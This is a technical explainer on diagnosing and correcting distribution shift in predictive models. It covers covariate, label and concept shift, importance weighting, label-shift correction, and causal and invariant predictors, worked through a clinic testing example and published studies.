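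target log-odds = source model's log-odds + δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + … + δₚxₚ

SGShift chooses the δs that best fit the labelled target cases, with a penalty proportional to the sum of the δs' absolute values. The penalty sets most δs to exactly zero, and the features whose δs are not zero are the candidates for what changed. At the new clinic, the odds of disease are six times as high after either test result. The ideal correction to a model that outputs the chance of disease at the source clinic would therefore be a constant, log 6, and no feature would be responsible.

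With many correlated features, some will get a non-zero δ by chance. A version called SGShift-K therefore adds a "knockoff" of each feature, a synthetic copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection to the outcome. It selects a feature only if that feature helps clearly more than its copy.

Lyu and colleagues tested this on three medical datasets by simulating outcomes with the effects of a few features changed. SGShift-K had average AUCs between 0.86 and 0.99 for ranking the changed features above the others, while three alternatives had average AUCs between 0.64 and 0.83. On one of the datasets, 100 labelled target cases were enough to find more than half of the changed features, and 500 were enough to find over 85%, with a false positive rate of 5%.

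With the real outcomes, a correction based on fewer than a third of the features recovered 90% of the lost performance, whereas reweighting for the input mix recovered at most 15%. In a model of COVID-19 hospitalisation, respiratory failure was the feature that changed most when the Omicron variant arrived, becoming less predictive of hospitalisation. This fits medical evidence that Omicron infects lung cells less readily.

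Their second case is less convincing. A model that predicted lupus from gene activity had an AUC of 1.0 for Europeans and 0.84 for Asians, and SGShift-K selected six genes to explain the gap. But the data covered 1,000 genes and only 149 Europeans, so overfitting may account for part of it. Lyu and colleagues caution that the method finds differences in prediction, not biological causes. It also cannot select a variable that nobody recorded. In the Maryland case, it might have selected features that correlate with education, but not education itself.

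### What unlabelled data can't settle

DetectShift, DISDE and SGShift all need target outcomes, which may take months to arrive. Suppose the new clinic knows only that 38% of its tests are positive, compared with 17% at the source. At least three explanations fit:

| | Label shift | Covariate shift | Worse laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who are ill | 40% | 19% | 10% |
| Positive tests among the ill | 80% | 92% | 80% |
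| Positive tests among the healthy | 10% | 25% | 33% |
| Ill among those who test positive | 84% | 47% | 21% |
| Error rate if the clinic flags nobody | 40% | 19% | 10% |
| Error rate if the clinic flags positives | 14% | 22% | 32% |

The clinic should flag patients who test positive if the cause is label shift, and nobody otherwise. More unlabelled results won't help it choose, because all three explanations predict that 38% of tests will be positive. Any method that uses only source data and unlabelled target data gives the same estimate of the error rate in all three cases, so it is wrong in at least two.

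Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even if we know the source distribution and the distribution of target inputs exactly, we can determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if our assumptions about the shift leave a single possible P(Y|X) in the target. Assuming covariate shift is enough if every target input also occurs in the source, because P(Y|X) stays the same. Assuming label shift is usually enough, because P(X|Y) stays the same and we can usually use it to work out the new class frequencies. Without any assumption about the shift, the clinic's disease rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

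The same problem affects the choice of features. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives an example with two features where no amount of labelled source data and unlabelled target data would show which one to rely on.

Researchers can weaken the assumptions but not remove them. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) proves that unlabelled data can be enough even when the outcome and some inputs change together, provided the remaining inputs keep the same relationship to the ones that changed. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) obtains a similar result under different conditions, including that every source class still occurs in the target.

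Estimates from unlabelled data can still work well in practice. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that the share of source cases above it equals the model's source accuracy. They then estimate the model's target accuracy as the share of target cases above the same threshold. On a range of image and text benchmarks, their estimates were two to four times as accurate as earlier methods'. This suggests that the shifts in those benchmarks have something in common, but a hospital has no guarantee that its own shift is similar.

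Unlabelled data can also rule out some explanations. If the test works as before, between 10% and 80% of results will be positive, whatever the disease rate. A clinic where only 5% were positive could therefore rule out a pure label shift.

### Labels, overlap and missing variables

A few outcomes can be more useful than any number of unlabelled results. If the new clinic checked 20 randomly chosen patients who had tested positive, it would expect to find about 17 ill under label shift, nine under covariate shift and four if the laboratory were worse. The choice has to be random because if doctors checked only the cases that looked most serious, they might find 17 ill patients under any of the three explanations.

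Labels don't help where the source and target barely overlap. Cai and colleagues state that DISDE isn't valid if the two share no inputs. If they share a few, the method still produces three numbers, but the middle one describes only the unusual cases that could have come from either place. Irrelevant detail may also cause poor overlap. For example, a domain classifier would separate the NIH and Mount Sinai chest X-rays almost perfectly, even if the patients' lungs were similar, because the images reveal which hospital they came from. Comparing learned features instead of raw images can restore the overlap, but the diagnosis then applies to those features.

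A diagnosis of concept shift also doesn't identify the cause, since an unrecorded variable can make a relationship appear to have changed. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) lists different standards of treatment and unrecorded genetic alterations among the possible causes. A hospital would account for treatment in the first case and order genetic tests in the second.

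This is a particular problem for methods that diagnose by elimination. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) proposes a sequence of checks for credit models that have become worse at separating good borrowers from bad ones. The lender first tests whether a change in the composition of its borrowers explains the decline, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes whatever remains to a decline in the model itself. The sequence is sensible and takes little work, but the remainder also includes the effects of missing variables and any errors in the earlier steps. It is better to label the remainder "unexplained" until there is direct evidence that the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed.

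### Before any target data exist

A developer about to sell a model to a new clinic has no data from that clinic to test. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) observes that strategies for adapting a model to its deployment distribution assume access to samples from that distribution. Stress tests such as those of Subbaswamy and colleagues need only source data, but the analyst has to specify which variables might change.

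That information must come from people who know the new setting. For the clinic, public health records might show that between 20% and 40% of similar patients have the disease, and the laboratory could report whether it uses the same equipment and procedures. If it does, flagging positives would give an error rate of 12% to 14%, compared with 20% to 40% for flagging nobody. The developer could therefore choose to flag positives before the first patient arrived.

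If the new laboratory instead gave false positives in a third of healthy patients, the choice would depend on the disease rate. At a disease rate of 20%, flagging positives would be wrong 31% of the time, and flagging nobody would be wrong 20% of the time. At 40%, flagging positives would be wrong 28% of the time, and flagging nobody 40%. The developer should therefore ask about the laboratory first, and needs a more precise disease rate only if the laboratory's false positive rate is high.

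## Remedies when only the input mix or the class frequencies change

A hospital that has found a pure covariate shift or a pure label shift can often correct for it without collecting new outcomes. It uses the source data to estimate the part of the distribution that has stayed the same, and unlabelled target data to estimate the part that has changed.

### Weighting for a new input mix

Under covariate shift, the source data show the right relationship between inputs and outcomes but contain the wrong mix of inputs. Importance weighting corrects the mix by counting each source case w(x) = q(x)/p(x) times, where p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of its input in the source and the target. The weighted average loss on source cases then equals the target risk:

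E_Q[ℓ] = Σ q(x) P(y|x) ℓ = Σ p(x) P(y|x) · (q(x)/p(x)) · ℓ = E_P[w(X) ℓ]

The sums run over every input x and outcome y, and ℓ is the loss on each pair. The first step uses the source's P(y|x) for the target, which is the covariate shift assumption. The second step multiplies and divides by p(x), so every target input must also occur in the source.

Suppose a covariate shift raises the share of positive tests from 17% at the source clinic to 38% at the new one. Each source patient with a positive test then gets a weight of 0.38/0.17, or 2.24, and each with a negative test gets 0.62/0.83, or 0.75. The classifier that flags nobody misses the 8% of source patients who are ill and test positive and the 2% who are ill and test negative. Its weighted error rate is 0.08 × 2.24 + 0.02 × 0.75, or 19.4%, which equals its true error rate at the new clinic.

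With hundreds of inputs, hardly any two patients match exactly, so nobody can find the weights by counting. A domain classifier can estimate them:

w(x) = (number of source cases / number of target cases) × P(target|x) / P(source|x)

For example, 10,000 source patients would have 1,700 positive tests, and 1,000 target patients would have 380. A good domain classifier would put the odds that a positive test came from the target at 380 to 1,700. Multiplying these odds by ten, because the source dataset is ten times as large, gives 2.24 again.

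The same structure appears in older statistical problems. *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (2026) points out that missing data is a covariate shift problem under standard assumptions. For example, if young people rarely answer a survey, the respondents are the source and the whole population is the target.

### The cost of large weights

Weighting makes an average noisier because a few cases can dominate it. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², estimates how many equally weighted cases would give a similarly precise average.

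In the version of the clinic example where the model's inputs include exposure to the disease, 10% of source patients and 70% of new patients had been exposed. Exposed patients have a weight of 7 and the others have a weight of 1/3. For 1,000 source patients, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 5,000. The effective sample size is therefore 200, which means the hospital's 1,000 weighted records provide only about as much information as 200 equally weighted ones would.

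The hospital might accept this loss of precision for exposure, which affects the disease. But the weights would be the same if a new billing system had handled 10% of the source records and 70% of the target records, and the hospital would lose the same precision without any benefit. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a main weakness of weighting with many inputs. The loss grows quickly with the number of inputs that shift. If one normally distributed measurement rises by one standard deviation, the effective sample size falls by a factor of e, from 1,000 to 368, and if ten independent measurements do so, it falls by a factor of about 22,000.

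Jiao and colleagues therefore use the source outcomes to learn a small set of features that predict the outcome, and estimate the weights from those features alone. If the features retain everything relevant to the outcome, the weights no longer depend on the billing system. Their bound on the predictor's excess risk then shrinks at a rate of n^(−β/(2β+d)) instead of n^(−β/(2β+p)), where n is the sample size, β is the smoothness of the functions, d is the number of features and p is the number of inputs. With β = 2, five features and 100 inputs, ten times as much data would reduce the bound by 40% instead of 4%. The method had the highest average accuracy of four variants across six datasets. However, if the learned features lose relevant information, P(Y|features) may differ between source and target even when P(Y|X) does not.

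A simpler option is to raise the weights to a power λ between 0 and 1, which pulls them toward 1. With λ = ½, the weights of 7 and 1/3 become 2.65 and 0.58, and the effective sample size rises from 200 to 615. But exposed patients then account for 34% of the weighted sample instead of 70%. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) argues against relying on a single λ and instead averages predictions from models fitted with different degrees of correction.

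### Models that gain little from weighting

Suppose the risk of a disease rises slowly until age 60 and steeply after that. A straight line fitted to mostly young source patients will be too flat for an older target population. Weighting the older source patients more heavily makes the line fit the target population better but younger patients worse. A model flexible enough to fit the true curve avoids this tradeoff, because the same curve is right for both populations.

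Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a general version. A model is well specified if some setting of its parameters gives the true P(Y|X). In that case, under some technical conditions, ordinary unweighted fitting is as good as any method in the worst case, up to a constant factor. Its excess target loss is roughly proportional to

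Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

I_S measures how precisely the source inputs determine the parameters, and I_T measures how much errors in the parameters matter for the target inputs. For a straight line through the origin, the numerator is the average of x² in the target divided by its average in the source. If target inputs are twice as large, the same accuracy takes four times as much data, and weighting can't remove the need for that extra data. If the model is misspecified, weighting can work better.

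A model's flexibility alone doesn't guarantee that weighting the training data is useless. Ge and colleagues suggest that large modern models are flexible enough to be approximately well specified, and that may be true. But their theorem covers models with a fixed set of parameters, and they cite a proof that unweighted fitting can be suboptimal for a more flexible class.

Weights may also have little effect on a neural network that has trained for long enough. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights had a large effect early in training, which then faded. After enough training, most of the weight ratios they tried, from 1:256 to 256:1, gave results indistinguishable from no weighting. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) links this to networks that can separate the classes in the training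 data perfectly, which leaves almost no training loss for the weights to multiply. Penalising large parameters (L2 regularisation) restored some of the effect, but the strength of the correction then depended on a setting with no obvious connection to the shift. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reached similar conclusions.

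By contrast, weighting improved the digit classifier of Maia Polo and colleagues, a logistic regression on pixel values that was almost certainly too simple to be well specified. A developer who doesn't use weights in training can still apply them to held-out source cases to estimate how well a finished model will do on the target, provided that only the input mix has changed.

### Correcting for new class frequencies

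Under label shift, a hospital first estimates how common each outcome has become. At the new clinic, 38% of tests are positive. If a fraction p of patients are ill and the test still detects 80% of cases, with false positives in 10% of healthy people, then

0.38 = 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p)

so p = 0.28/0.7 = 0.4. The clinic has found its disease rate without diagnosing anyone.

It can then adjust the predicted probabilities. By Bayes' theorem, each outcome's probability is multiplied by its new frequency divided by its old one, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. For a patient with a positive test:

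1. The source probabilities are 47% ill and 53% healthy.
2. Illness has become four times as common (0.4/0.1), and health two-thirds as common (0.6/0.9).
3. The products are 1.88 and 0.35.
4. Dividing 1.88 by the sum gives an 84% chance of disease.

After a negative test, the same calculation raises the chance from 2% to 13%. The adjusted classifier therefore flags patients who test positive, and accuracy rises from 60% to 86%.

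Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend the first step to any number of classes. They use held-out source data to build a confusion matrix C, whose entries show how often the classifier predicts class i when the true class is j. Let μ be the list of frequencies with which it predicts each class in the target. Under label shift, μ = Cw, where w contains the ratio of new to old frequency for each class, so w = C⁻¹μ. (Epidemiologists had described a similar estimator in 1966, as Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper.)

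The classifier can be biased or inaccurate, but every target class must occur in the source, and the matrix must be invertible. The classifier that flags nobody fails the second condition because it makes the same decision for ill and healthy patients, so the calculation above used test results instead. Lipton and colleagues recommend using predicted probabilities in such cases. The source model's average predicted chance of disease is 38% for ill patients and 7% for healthy ones, which is enough to recover p = 0.4.

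A weak classifier gives an imprecise estimate of the disease rate. With 1,000 patients at the new clinic, the margin of error for the share of positive tests is about three percentage points. Dividing by 0.7, the difference between the positive rates for ill and healthy patients, gives a margin of about four points for the disease rate. If the test were positive for 45% of ill patients and 35% of healthy ones, the divisor would be 0.1 and the margin about 30 points. These margins treat the two rates as known, although they are also estimated from a sample. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) develops finite-sample confidence regions for the weights.

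The main alternative is maximum likelihood, which can start from the source disease rate, adjust every patient's probability, take the average as the new rate, and repeat. At the new clinic, the estimates would be 10%, 19%, 28%, 34%, 37% and so on towards 40%. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes this and the confusion-matrix approach as the state of the art, but warns that maximum likelihood needs reasonably accurate probabilities. According to *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025), a version that first calibrates the probabilities has outperformed the matrix methods. (Calibration means that about 47% of the patients given a 47% chance of disease are in fact ill.)

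Lipton and colleagues use the estimated weights to retrain the classifier instead of adjusting its outputs. Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of such weights can fade as a neural network trains, so adjusting the outputs seems safer for these models.

### Applying the wrong correction

If the clinic misidentifies the type of shift, its correction may leave the classifier no better or make it worse. The table shows accuracy after each correction under each of the three earlier explanations for the rise in positive tests.

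| What really changed | No correction | Covariate weighting | Label-shift correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 60% | 60% | 86% |
| Covariate shift | 80.6% | 80.6% | 78.4% |
| Worse laboratory | 90% | 90% | 68% |

Covariate weighting has no effect on the classifier in any row. It counts every positive test 2.24 times, whether the patient is ill or healthy, so 47% of patients with a positive test are still ill in the weighted data. There are only two possible inputs, and the model is already flexible enough to fit both. The weights also give an estimated accuracy of 80.6%, which is about 20 points too high if the true change is label shift and the accuracy is 60%.

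The label-shift correction estimates a disease rate of 40% in every row, because it depends only on the share of positive tests, which does not change. It therefore flags patients who test positive and predicts 86% accuracy. Flagging them lowers the clinic's accuracy by about two points under covariate shift and by 22 points with a worse laboratory, so the clinic should check some patients before it adopts the correction.

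Lipton and colleagues warn that the correction can also do harm when nothing has changed, because random variation in the sample causes an unnecessary adjustment. They propose correcting only after a statistical test detects a shift.

### Missing overlap and approximate label shift

Both corrections assume overlap, so neither can help when an adult clinic starts to admit children. Partial overlap can also cause problems. If a normally distributed measurement rises by one standard deviation, every value remains possible in both populations, but the weights grow without limit at the high end. Standard theory often assumes bounded weights, and *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) develops methods for unbounded ones.

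Medical records can have so many variables that good overlap is unlikely. In *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) used more than 15,000 features per patient and concluded that even their large dataset covered the possible inputs too thinly to estimate P(Y|X) directly. They compared the performance of old and new models instead.

Label shift rarely holds exactly either. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) notes that as COVID-19 rates changed, so did treatments, the ages of infected people and the virus. It studies "relaxed" label shift, in which class frequencies can change by any amount but P(X|Y) changes only a little.

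A small violation of the assumption that only the class frequencies change may be harmless. Suppose 40% of patients at the new clinic are ill and the false positive rate has also risen, from 10% to 15%. Then 41% of tests are positive, and the clinic overestimates the disease rate at 44%. It still flags patients who test positive, and its accuracy is 83%, compared with 60% without the correction. The estimate would have to be much further off to change the decision.

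### Aligning learned features

DANN, which didn't help with the satellite images, is one of several methods that align the features a network learns from the source and the target, in the hope that a classifier trained on the source features will then work on the target. Alignment can remove irrelevant differences, such as the style of an image, but it backfires when class frequencies differ, as they may have between the satellite datasets.

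In the clinic example, suppose alignment is perfect, so the features have the same distribution at both clinics. Any classifier that uses them must then flag the same share of patients, s, at both. Since 10% of patients are ill at the source clinic and 40% at the new one, its error rates are at least |s − 10%| and |s − 40%|. Whatever s is, the two error rates add up to at least 30 percentage points. Flagging patients who test positive on the original test gives error rates of 11% and 14%, a total of 25 points, which no classifier using the perfectly aligned features could match.

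Garg, Erickson and colleagues tested 13 adaptation methods, including alignment, on 560 pairs of source and target datasets, varying the class frequencies in the target. The pairs came from 14 collections of images, text and tables. Many methods beat a model trained only on source data when class frequencies barely changed. On images, when the frequencies changed severely, nearly all the methods did worse than that model, including ones that don't use alignment, such as training on the model's own predictions for the target data.

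Two additions helped:

1. During training, sample equal numbers from each class in the source and, using the model's own guesses, in the target. The different class frequencies then no longer distort the adaptation.
2. After training, estimate the real target frequencies, multiply each class's predicted probability by its estimated frequency, and rescale.

Together these often added 2 to 10 points of accuracy when class frequencies changed greatly, and made less than half a point of difference when the frequencies stayed the same. No method was best everywhere. For text, the best overall was a model trained only on source data, followed by the second addition.

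These results are good evidence that correcting for class frequencies helps even when label shift is only approximate. But the changes in class frequency came from resampling the target data, so the benchmark doesn't show how often real shifts are close enough to label shift for the correction to work.

### How much reweighting explains in practice

Real data provide a harder test of the covariate shift assumption. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analysed 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated the same social science experiments. For each pair of sites, they pretended to know the full results at one but only the participants' characteristics at the other, such as age, gender, education, income and political views. They adjusted the first site's result for these characteristics and calculated a range that should contain the second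 site's result 95% of the time.

The adjusted ranges contained it less often than that. In some cases they did worse than ranges that ignored the shift, because the adjustment made the researchers' method underestimate the remaining uncertainty. Adjustment also did not reliably bring the first site's estimate closer to the second's. The laboratories had tried to follow identical procedures, so I would expect covariate adjustment to work at least as well between them as between two ordinary hospitals. Jin and colleagues also cite a study of welfare-to-work programmes in which differences in participants' recorded characteristics explained less than 10% of the variation between sites.

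The recorded characteristics were still useful for predicting how large the unexplained change, or concept shift, might be. Jin and colleagues measured the shift in characteristics as the typical difference in averages between sites, in standard deviations. They measured the concept shift in a similar way, using the part of the outcome that the characteristics didn't predict. The concept shift was usually smaller than the shift in characteristics, and it tended to be larger between sites whose participants differed more. This pattern appeared only after they standardised both measures.

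This suggests a simple range for the result at a new site:

adjusted estimate ± (shift in characteristics × standard deviation of the unpredicted part)

For example, if participants typically differ by 0.1 standard deviations and the unpredicted part has a standard deviation of 20 points, the range is the adjusted estimate plus or minus 2 points. In most cases, these ranges contained the true result about 95% of the time and were much narrower than ranges based on a worst-case concept shift.

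Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which many small, random changes affect recorded and unrecorded characteristics alike. They caution that it may not hold if one study recruits students and another recruits only middle-aged people, since that change isn't random.

The move to the new clinic isn't random either, and the rule fails there. The share of positive tests rises by 0.56 standard deviations. Weighting predicts a disease rate of 19%, and the unpredicted part has a standard deviation of 25 points, so the rule allows an error of 0.56 × 25 = 14 points either way, giving a range of 5% to 33%. The true rate is 40%, because the disease became four times as common while everything else stayed the same.

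## Remedies when the relationship between inputs and outcome changes

Importance weighting and the label-shift correction both work without new outcomes because the source data still describe one factor of the target distribution correctly. Neither is reliable when P(Y|X) changes and P(X|Y) isn't known to have stayed the same. Suppose doctors at one hospital order a certain blood test at night mainly for patients who worry them. A million records from that hospital would show precisely how well a night-time order predicts illness there, but no number of them could show whether doctors at a second hospital have the same habit or nurses there test everybody at night. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, make the general point that no amount of source data can determine which features will keep the same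 relationship to the outcome.

The developer can build a stable predictor, which uses only relationships that should also hold in the target. Alternatively, the developer can obtain new information, such as outcomes from the target or a variable that explains why the relationship changed.

### Three levels of stable predictor

The causal framework of Subbaswamy and colleagues starts with a graph of how the data arise. The developer labels an arrow unstable if it may change. A path in the graph is open if, given the inputs already in use, knowing the variable at one end gives information about the variable at the other. A predictor is stable if no open path between its inputs and the outcome contains an unstable arrow, and if the mechanism that produces the outcome doesn't change.

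In an invented example about the timing of blood tests, 40% of patients at every hospital are ill. By day, the test is positive for 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. The marker it measures rises at night in everyone, so the figures rise to 90% and 40%. At the source hospital, doctors test 90% of ill patients at night but only 5% of healthy ones. The graph has arrows from illness to timing, illness to result, and timing to result. Only the arrow from illness to timing is unstable.

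A model that uses every association in the source data flags everyone who had a test at night and ignores the result. It is 93% accurate at the source and useless wherever doctors have other habits. The framework has three levels of remedy:

- A conditional predictor, P(Y|Z), uses only a subset Z of the inputs. Here the developer must drop the timing and also the result, because the result partly reveals the timing. That leaves only the disease rate, so the predictor flags nobody.
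- An interventional predictor, P(Y|Z, do(W)), treats a variable W as if somebody had set it from outside, for example by testing patients on a fixed schedule. In the example, P(ill | result, do(time)) is proportional to P(ill) × P(result | ill, time). The timing helps to interpret the result but no longer counts as evidence of illness. A positive result means an 84% chance of illness by day and 60% at night, so the predictor flags all positives.
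- A counterfactual predictor replaces the unstable mechanism with a different one. To protect against the worst case, the developer looks for the testing habit under which even the best predictor would be least accurate, and trains the model as if the data came from there. In the example, doctors with that habit test about 95% of healthy patients and 63% of ill ones at night. A positive result at night and a negative one by day are then each equally likely to come from an ill patient or a healthy one. The safest rule flags all daytime positives, a random 96% of night-time positives and a random 32% of daytime negatives. It catches about 86% of the ill and clears about 62% of the healthy both by day and at night, so its accuracy doesn't depend on when doctors test.

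| Predictor | Source hospital | Timing unrelated to illness | All healthy patients tested at night, all ill patients by day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses every association | 93% | 50% | 0% |
| Conditional | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Interventional | 89% | 79% | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 72% | 72% | 72% |

The last column gives the worst-case accuracy of each of the four predictors across all testing habits. The worst case improves from level to level because each level removes unstable arrows more precisely. Dropping variables also discards a lot of stable information, intervening on a variable removes all the arrows into it, and a counterfactual can remove or replace a single arrow. Conditional predictors are special cases of interventional ones, and interventional predictors are special cases of counterfactual ones, so moving up a level can't lower the best achievable worst-case accuracy.

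Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that if the loss has an upper limit, some counterfactual predictor achieves the lowest possible worst-case error. Interventional predictors generally don't achieve it. But interventional and counterfactual predictors need stronger assumptions than conditional ones. A developer can always fit a conditional predictor to the source data, but an unmeasured common cause can make an interventional predictor impossible to estimate. Counterfactual predictors may also require assumptions about the mathematical form of the mechanisms.

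The table also shows that the counterfactual predictor beats the interventional one in the worst case but does worse at the other two hospitals. Subbaswamy and colleagues found a similar trade-off in the records of 278,947 hospital visits that began in the emergency department, 2.3% of which involved sepsis. They marked the arrow from sepsis to whether doctors ordered a lactate test as unstable, and simulated 100 datasets with different test-ordering habits by reweighting the records. They measured error by the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0).

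All three stable models outperformed the unprotected one when the odds of getting the test were less than about 2.7 times as high for patients with sepsis as for similar patients without it. The counterfactual model scored almost the same under every ordering habit. Its worst score was the best of any model's, but only slightly better than the interventional model's. When doctors focused testing more on patients with sepsis, the interventional model improved and the counterfactual one didn't, so the interventional model might well be better on average. The counterfactual model also lost its advantage when the researchers switched to the log loss, which has no upper limit. A hospital that doesn't expect the worst ordering habit would therefore probably choose the interventional model.

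The simulated hospitals in this experiment matched the researchers' graph by construction. Real hospitals may not match it, and one missing or reversed arrow can turn a stable predictor into an unstable one. The guarantee also requires the mechanism behind the outcome to stay the same. At the two clinics in the main example, the mechanism that makes people ill changed, so marking arrows into the other variables would not have helped.

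### Learning stability from several environments

Few developers could draw a reliable graph of hundreds of variables. Some methods instead look for relationships that are the same in several source datasets, or environments, such as records from different hospitals. These methods assume that the same relationships will hold in a new environment.

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) tests every subset S of the features to see whether P(Y|X_S) is the same in all environments. It keeps only the features that belong to every subset that passes. If the environments differ in enough ways, these features are the direct causes of the outcome.

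Testing every subset is impractical with many features and makes little sense for the pixels of an image. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) therefore learns new features from the data and requires a single classifier built on them to be the best possible one in every environment at once. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) gives the usual condition for a model f and any two environments e and e′:

E_e[Y | f(X)] = E_e′[Y | f(X)]

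For example, if 30% of the patients to whom the model assigns a 30% risk are ill at one hospital, the same must be true at every other hospital.

Both methods can fail when the source environments differ in fewer ways than the target does. Kostin and colleagues show this with an outcome Y that has two causes, X₁ and X₂, and two symptoms, X₃ and X₄:

- Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise
- X₃ = Y + noise
- X₄ = Y + noise

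Each noise term and each cause has a variance of 1. In the target, X₁ and X₂ are higher by an amount t, and X₃ is higher by t for any given value of Y. The rise in the causes does not harm a model that uses both, because Y rises with them. But a model that uses all four features in effect averages three estimates of Y, namely X₁ + X₂, X₃ and X₄. Its squared error is 1/3 in the source. In the target, X₃ is too high by t as an estimate of Y, so the average is too high by t/3 and the squared error grows by t²/9.

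| Features in the model | Squared error in the target | If t = 1 | If t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| X₁ and X₂ (both causes) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| X₁, X₂ and X₄ | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| X₁ only | 2 + t² | 3.00 | 11.00 |

Suppose the developer has two source environments that differ only in X₁. Every subset that includes X₁ passes the ICP test, so ICP keeps only X₁, which is the worst choice in the table. IRM produces a model that uses all four features, because the relationship between those features and Y was the same in both sources. Neither method finds the best stable set (X₁, X₂ and X₄), because the sources contain no sign that X₃ will change.

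The developer also can't easily detect such a failure in advance. Subbaswamy and colleagues object that IRM doesn't identify what differed between the environments, so nobody can say which new hospitals the model is safe for. With a graph, the developer at least has a list of the changes the model should withstand.

### Causal features on real data

If causal relationships really are more stable than other associations, a model that uses only the causes of an outcome should lose less accuracy in a new place. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They sorted the features of each task using published research and medical advice. In the diabetes task, for example, where the source and target differed by race, they used these groups:

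- causal features, such as education, sex and past smoking
- arguably causal features, which also included obesity and diet (these may contribute to diabetes but may also change after a diagnosis)
- anti-causal features, such as high blood pressure and heart disease, which diabetes can bring about

Models that used all the features had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, on all 16 tasks, both on familiar data and in the new domain. On seven tasks, they also lost significantly less accuracy in the new domain than models that used only the causal features. The causal model had the smaller drop only on hospital mortality, where it predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

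The causal models may have performed poorly because the selection was so strict, leaving only five of 7,491 features in the hospital mortality task. Models using the broader set of arguably causal features did better. On 15 tasks, their drop in accuracy was indistinguishable from that of models using all the features, but they were still no more accurate in the new domain. Adding anti-causal features (effects of the outcome, such as symptoms) improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had any, although causal theory warns against such features because they can be unstable.

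Methods designed to find stable relationships did no better. ICP returned any features in only one of the six tasks for which Nastl and Hardt report its results. Eight tasks had enough source domains to run IRM and four related methods, which never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. The one unusual result came from predicting whether students answer a question correctly, where removing the tested skill from the inputs improved accuracy in the new domain. This doesn't support causal selection either, because the skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer.

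### What causal theory guarantees

These results don't contradict the theorem behind causal prediction, which concerns the worst case. It states that the causal coefficients minimise the highest error over all possible interventions on the features, on three conditions:

- The features include every direct cause of the outcome.
- The mechanism that produces the outcome stays the same.
- The interventions can be arbitrarily large.

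The theorem doesn't imply that causal features are best for any particular target. In the example of Kostin and colleagues, the model with all four features beats the two causes until t reaches about 2.4, which is 2.4 times the standard deviation of the noise. Nastl and Hardt's own simulations also needed a strong shift before the causal features came out ahead. A move from one US state to another is a real shift, but it is hardly an arbitrarily large intervention on every feature. (Anchor regression and other methods for shifts of limited size occupy the middle ground.)

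Nastl and Hardt accept the theorem and dispute only how often its conditions hold. They note that causal relationships themselves vary from place to place, which violates the second condition. For instance, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did much less in California. Social scientists tend to find such variation unsurprising.

Their suggested explanation for why ordinary models succeed is less convincing. They argue that if the domains are reweighted versions of one another, the best classifier in one is also the best in the others. This is true if the weights depend only on the inputs. The two clinics in the main example are also reweighted versions of each other, but their weights depend on the outcome. Ill patients have four times as much weight in one clinic as in the other, which changes the best rule from flagging nobody to flagging everyone with a positive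 test.

The study is strong evidence against choosing causal features by default for tables of social and medical data. It is weaker evidence about cases where someone knows that a particular relationship will no longer hold, such as when a hospital is about to change its testing schedule. Nastl and Hardt themselves suggest that causal methods might be useful for predicting hospital mortality before and after a change of records system.

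### Adding the missing variable

Another reply to Nastl and Hardt is that extra features help because they are proxies for an unmeasured variable. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, argue that distribution shifts usually come from changes in a hidden variable that affects both the inputs and the outcome. For example, in the task of predicting who receives food stamps, each state's economic policies may influence both household income and food stamp use.

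If C is the hidden variable, then

P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X, c) P(c|X)

where the sum runs over the values c of C. P(Y|X) can therefore change when only P(c|X) does, even if P(Y|X, C) stays the same. A developer who records C and adds it to the inputs turns an unexplained concept shift into a covariate shift.

The version of the clinic example in which the disease spreads by contact shows how much this can help. Among patients with a positive test, 29% had been exposed at the source clinic and 89% at the new one. Once exposure is known, a positive test means the same at both clinics, so a model that receives both inputs can use the same rule at both, flagging only exposed patients with a positive test. This rule is 94% accurate at the source clinic and 88% at the new one, where the classifier that flags nobody is 60% accurate. The improvement requires no outcome data from the new clinic, but it does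 require exposure records for patients at both clinics.

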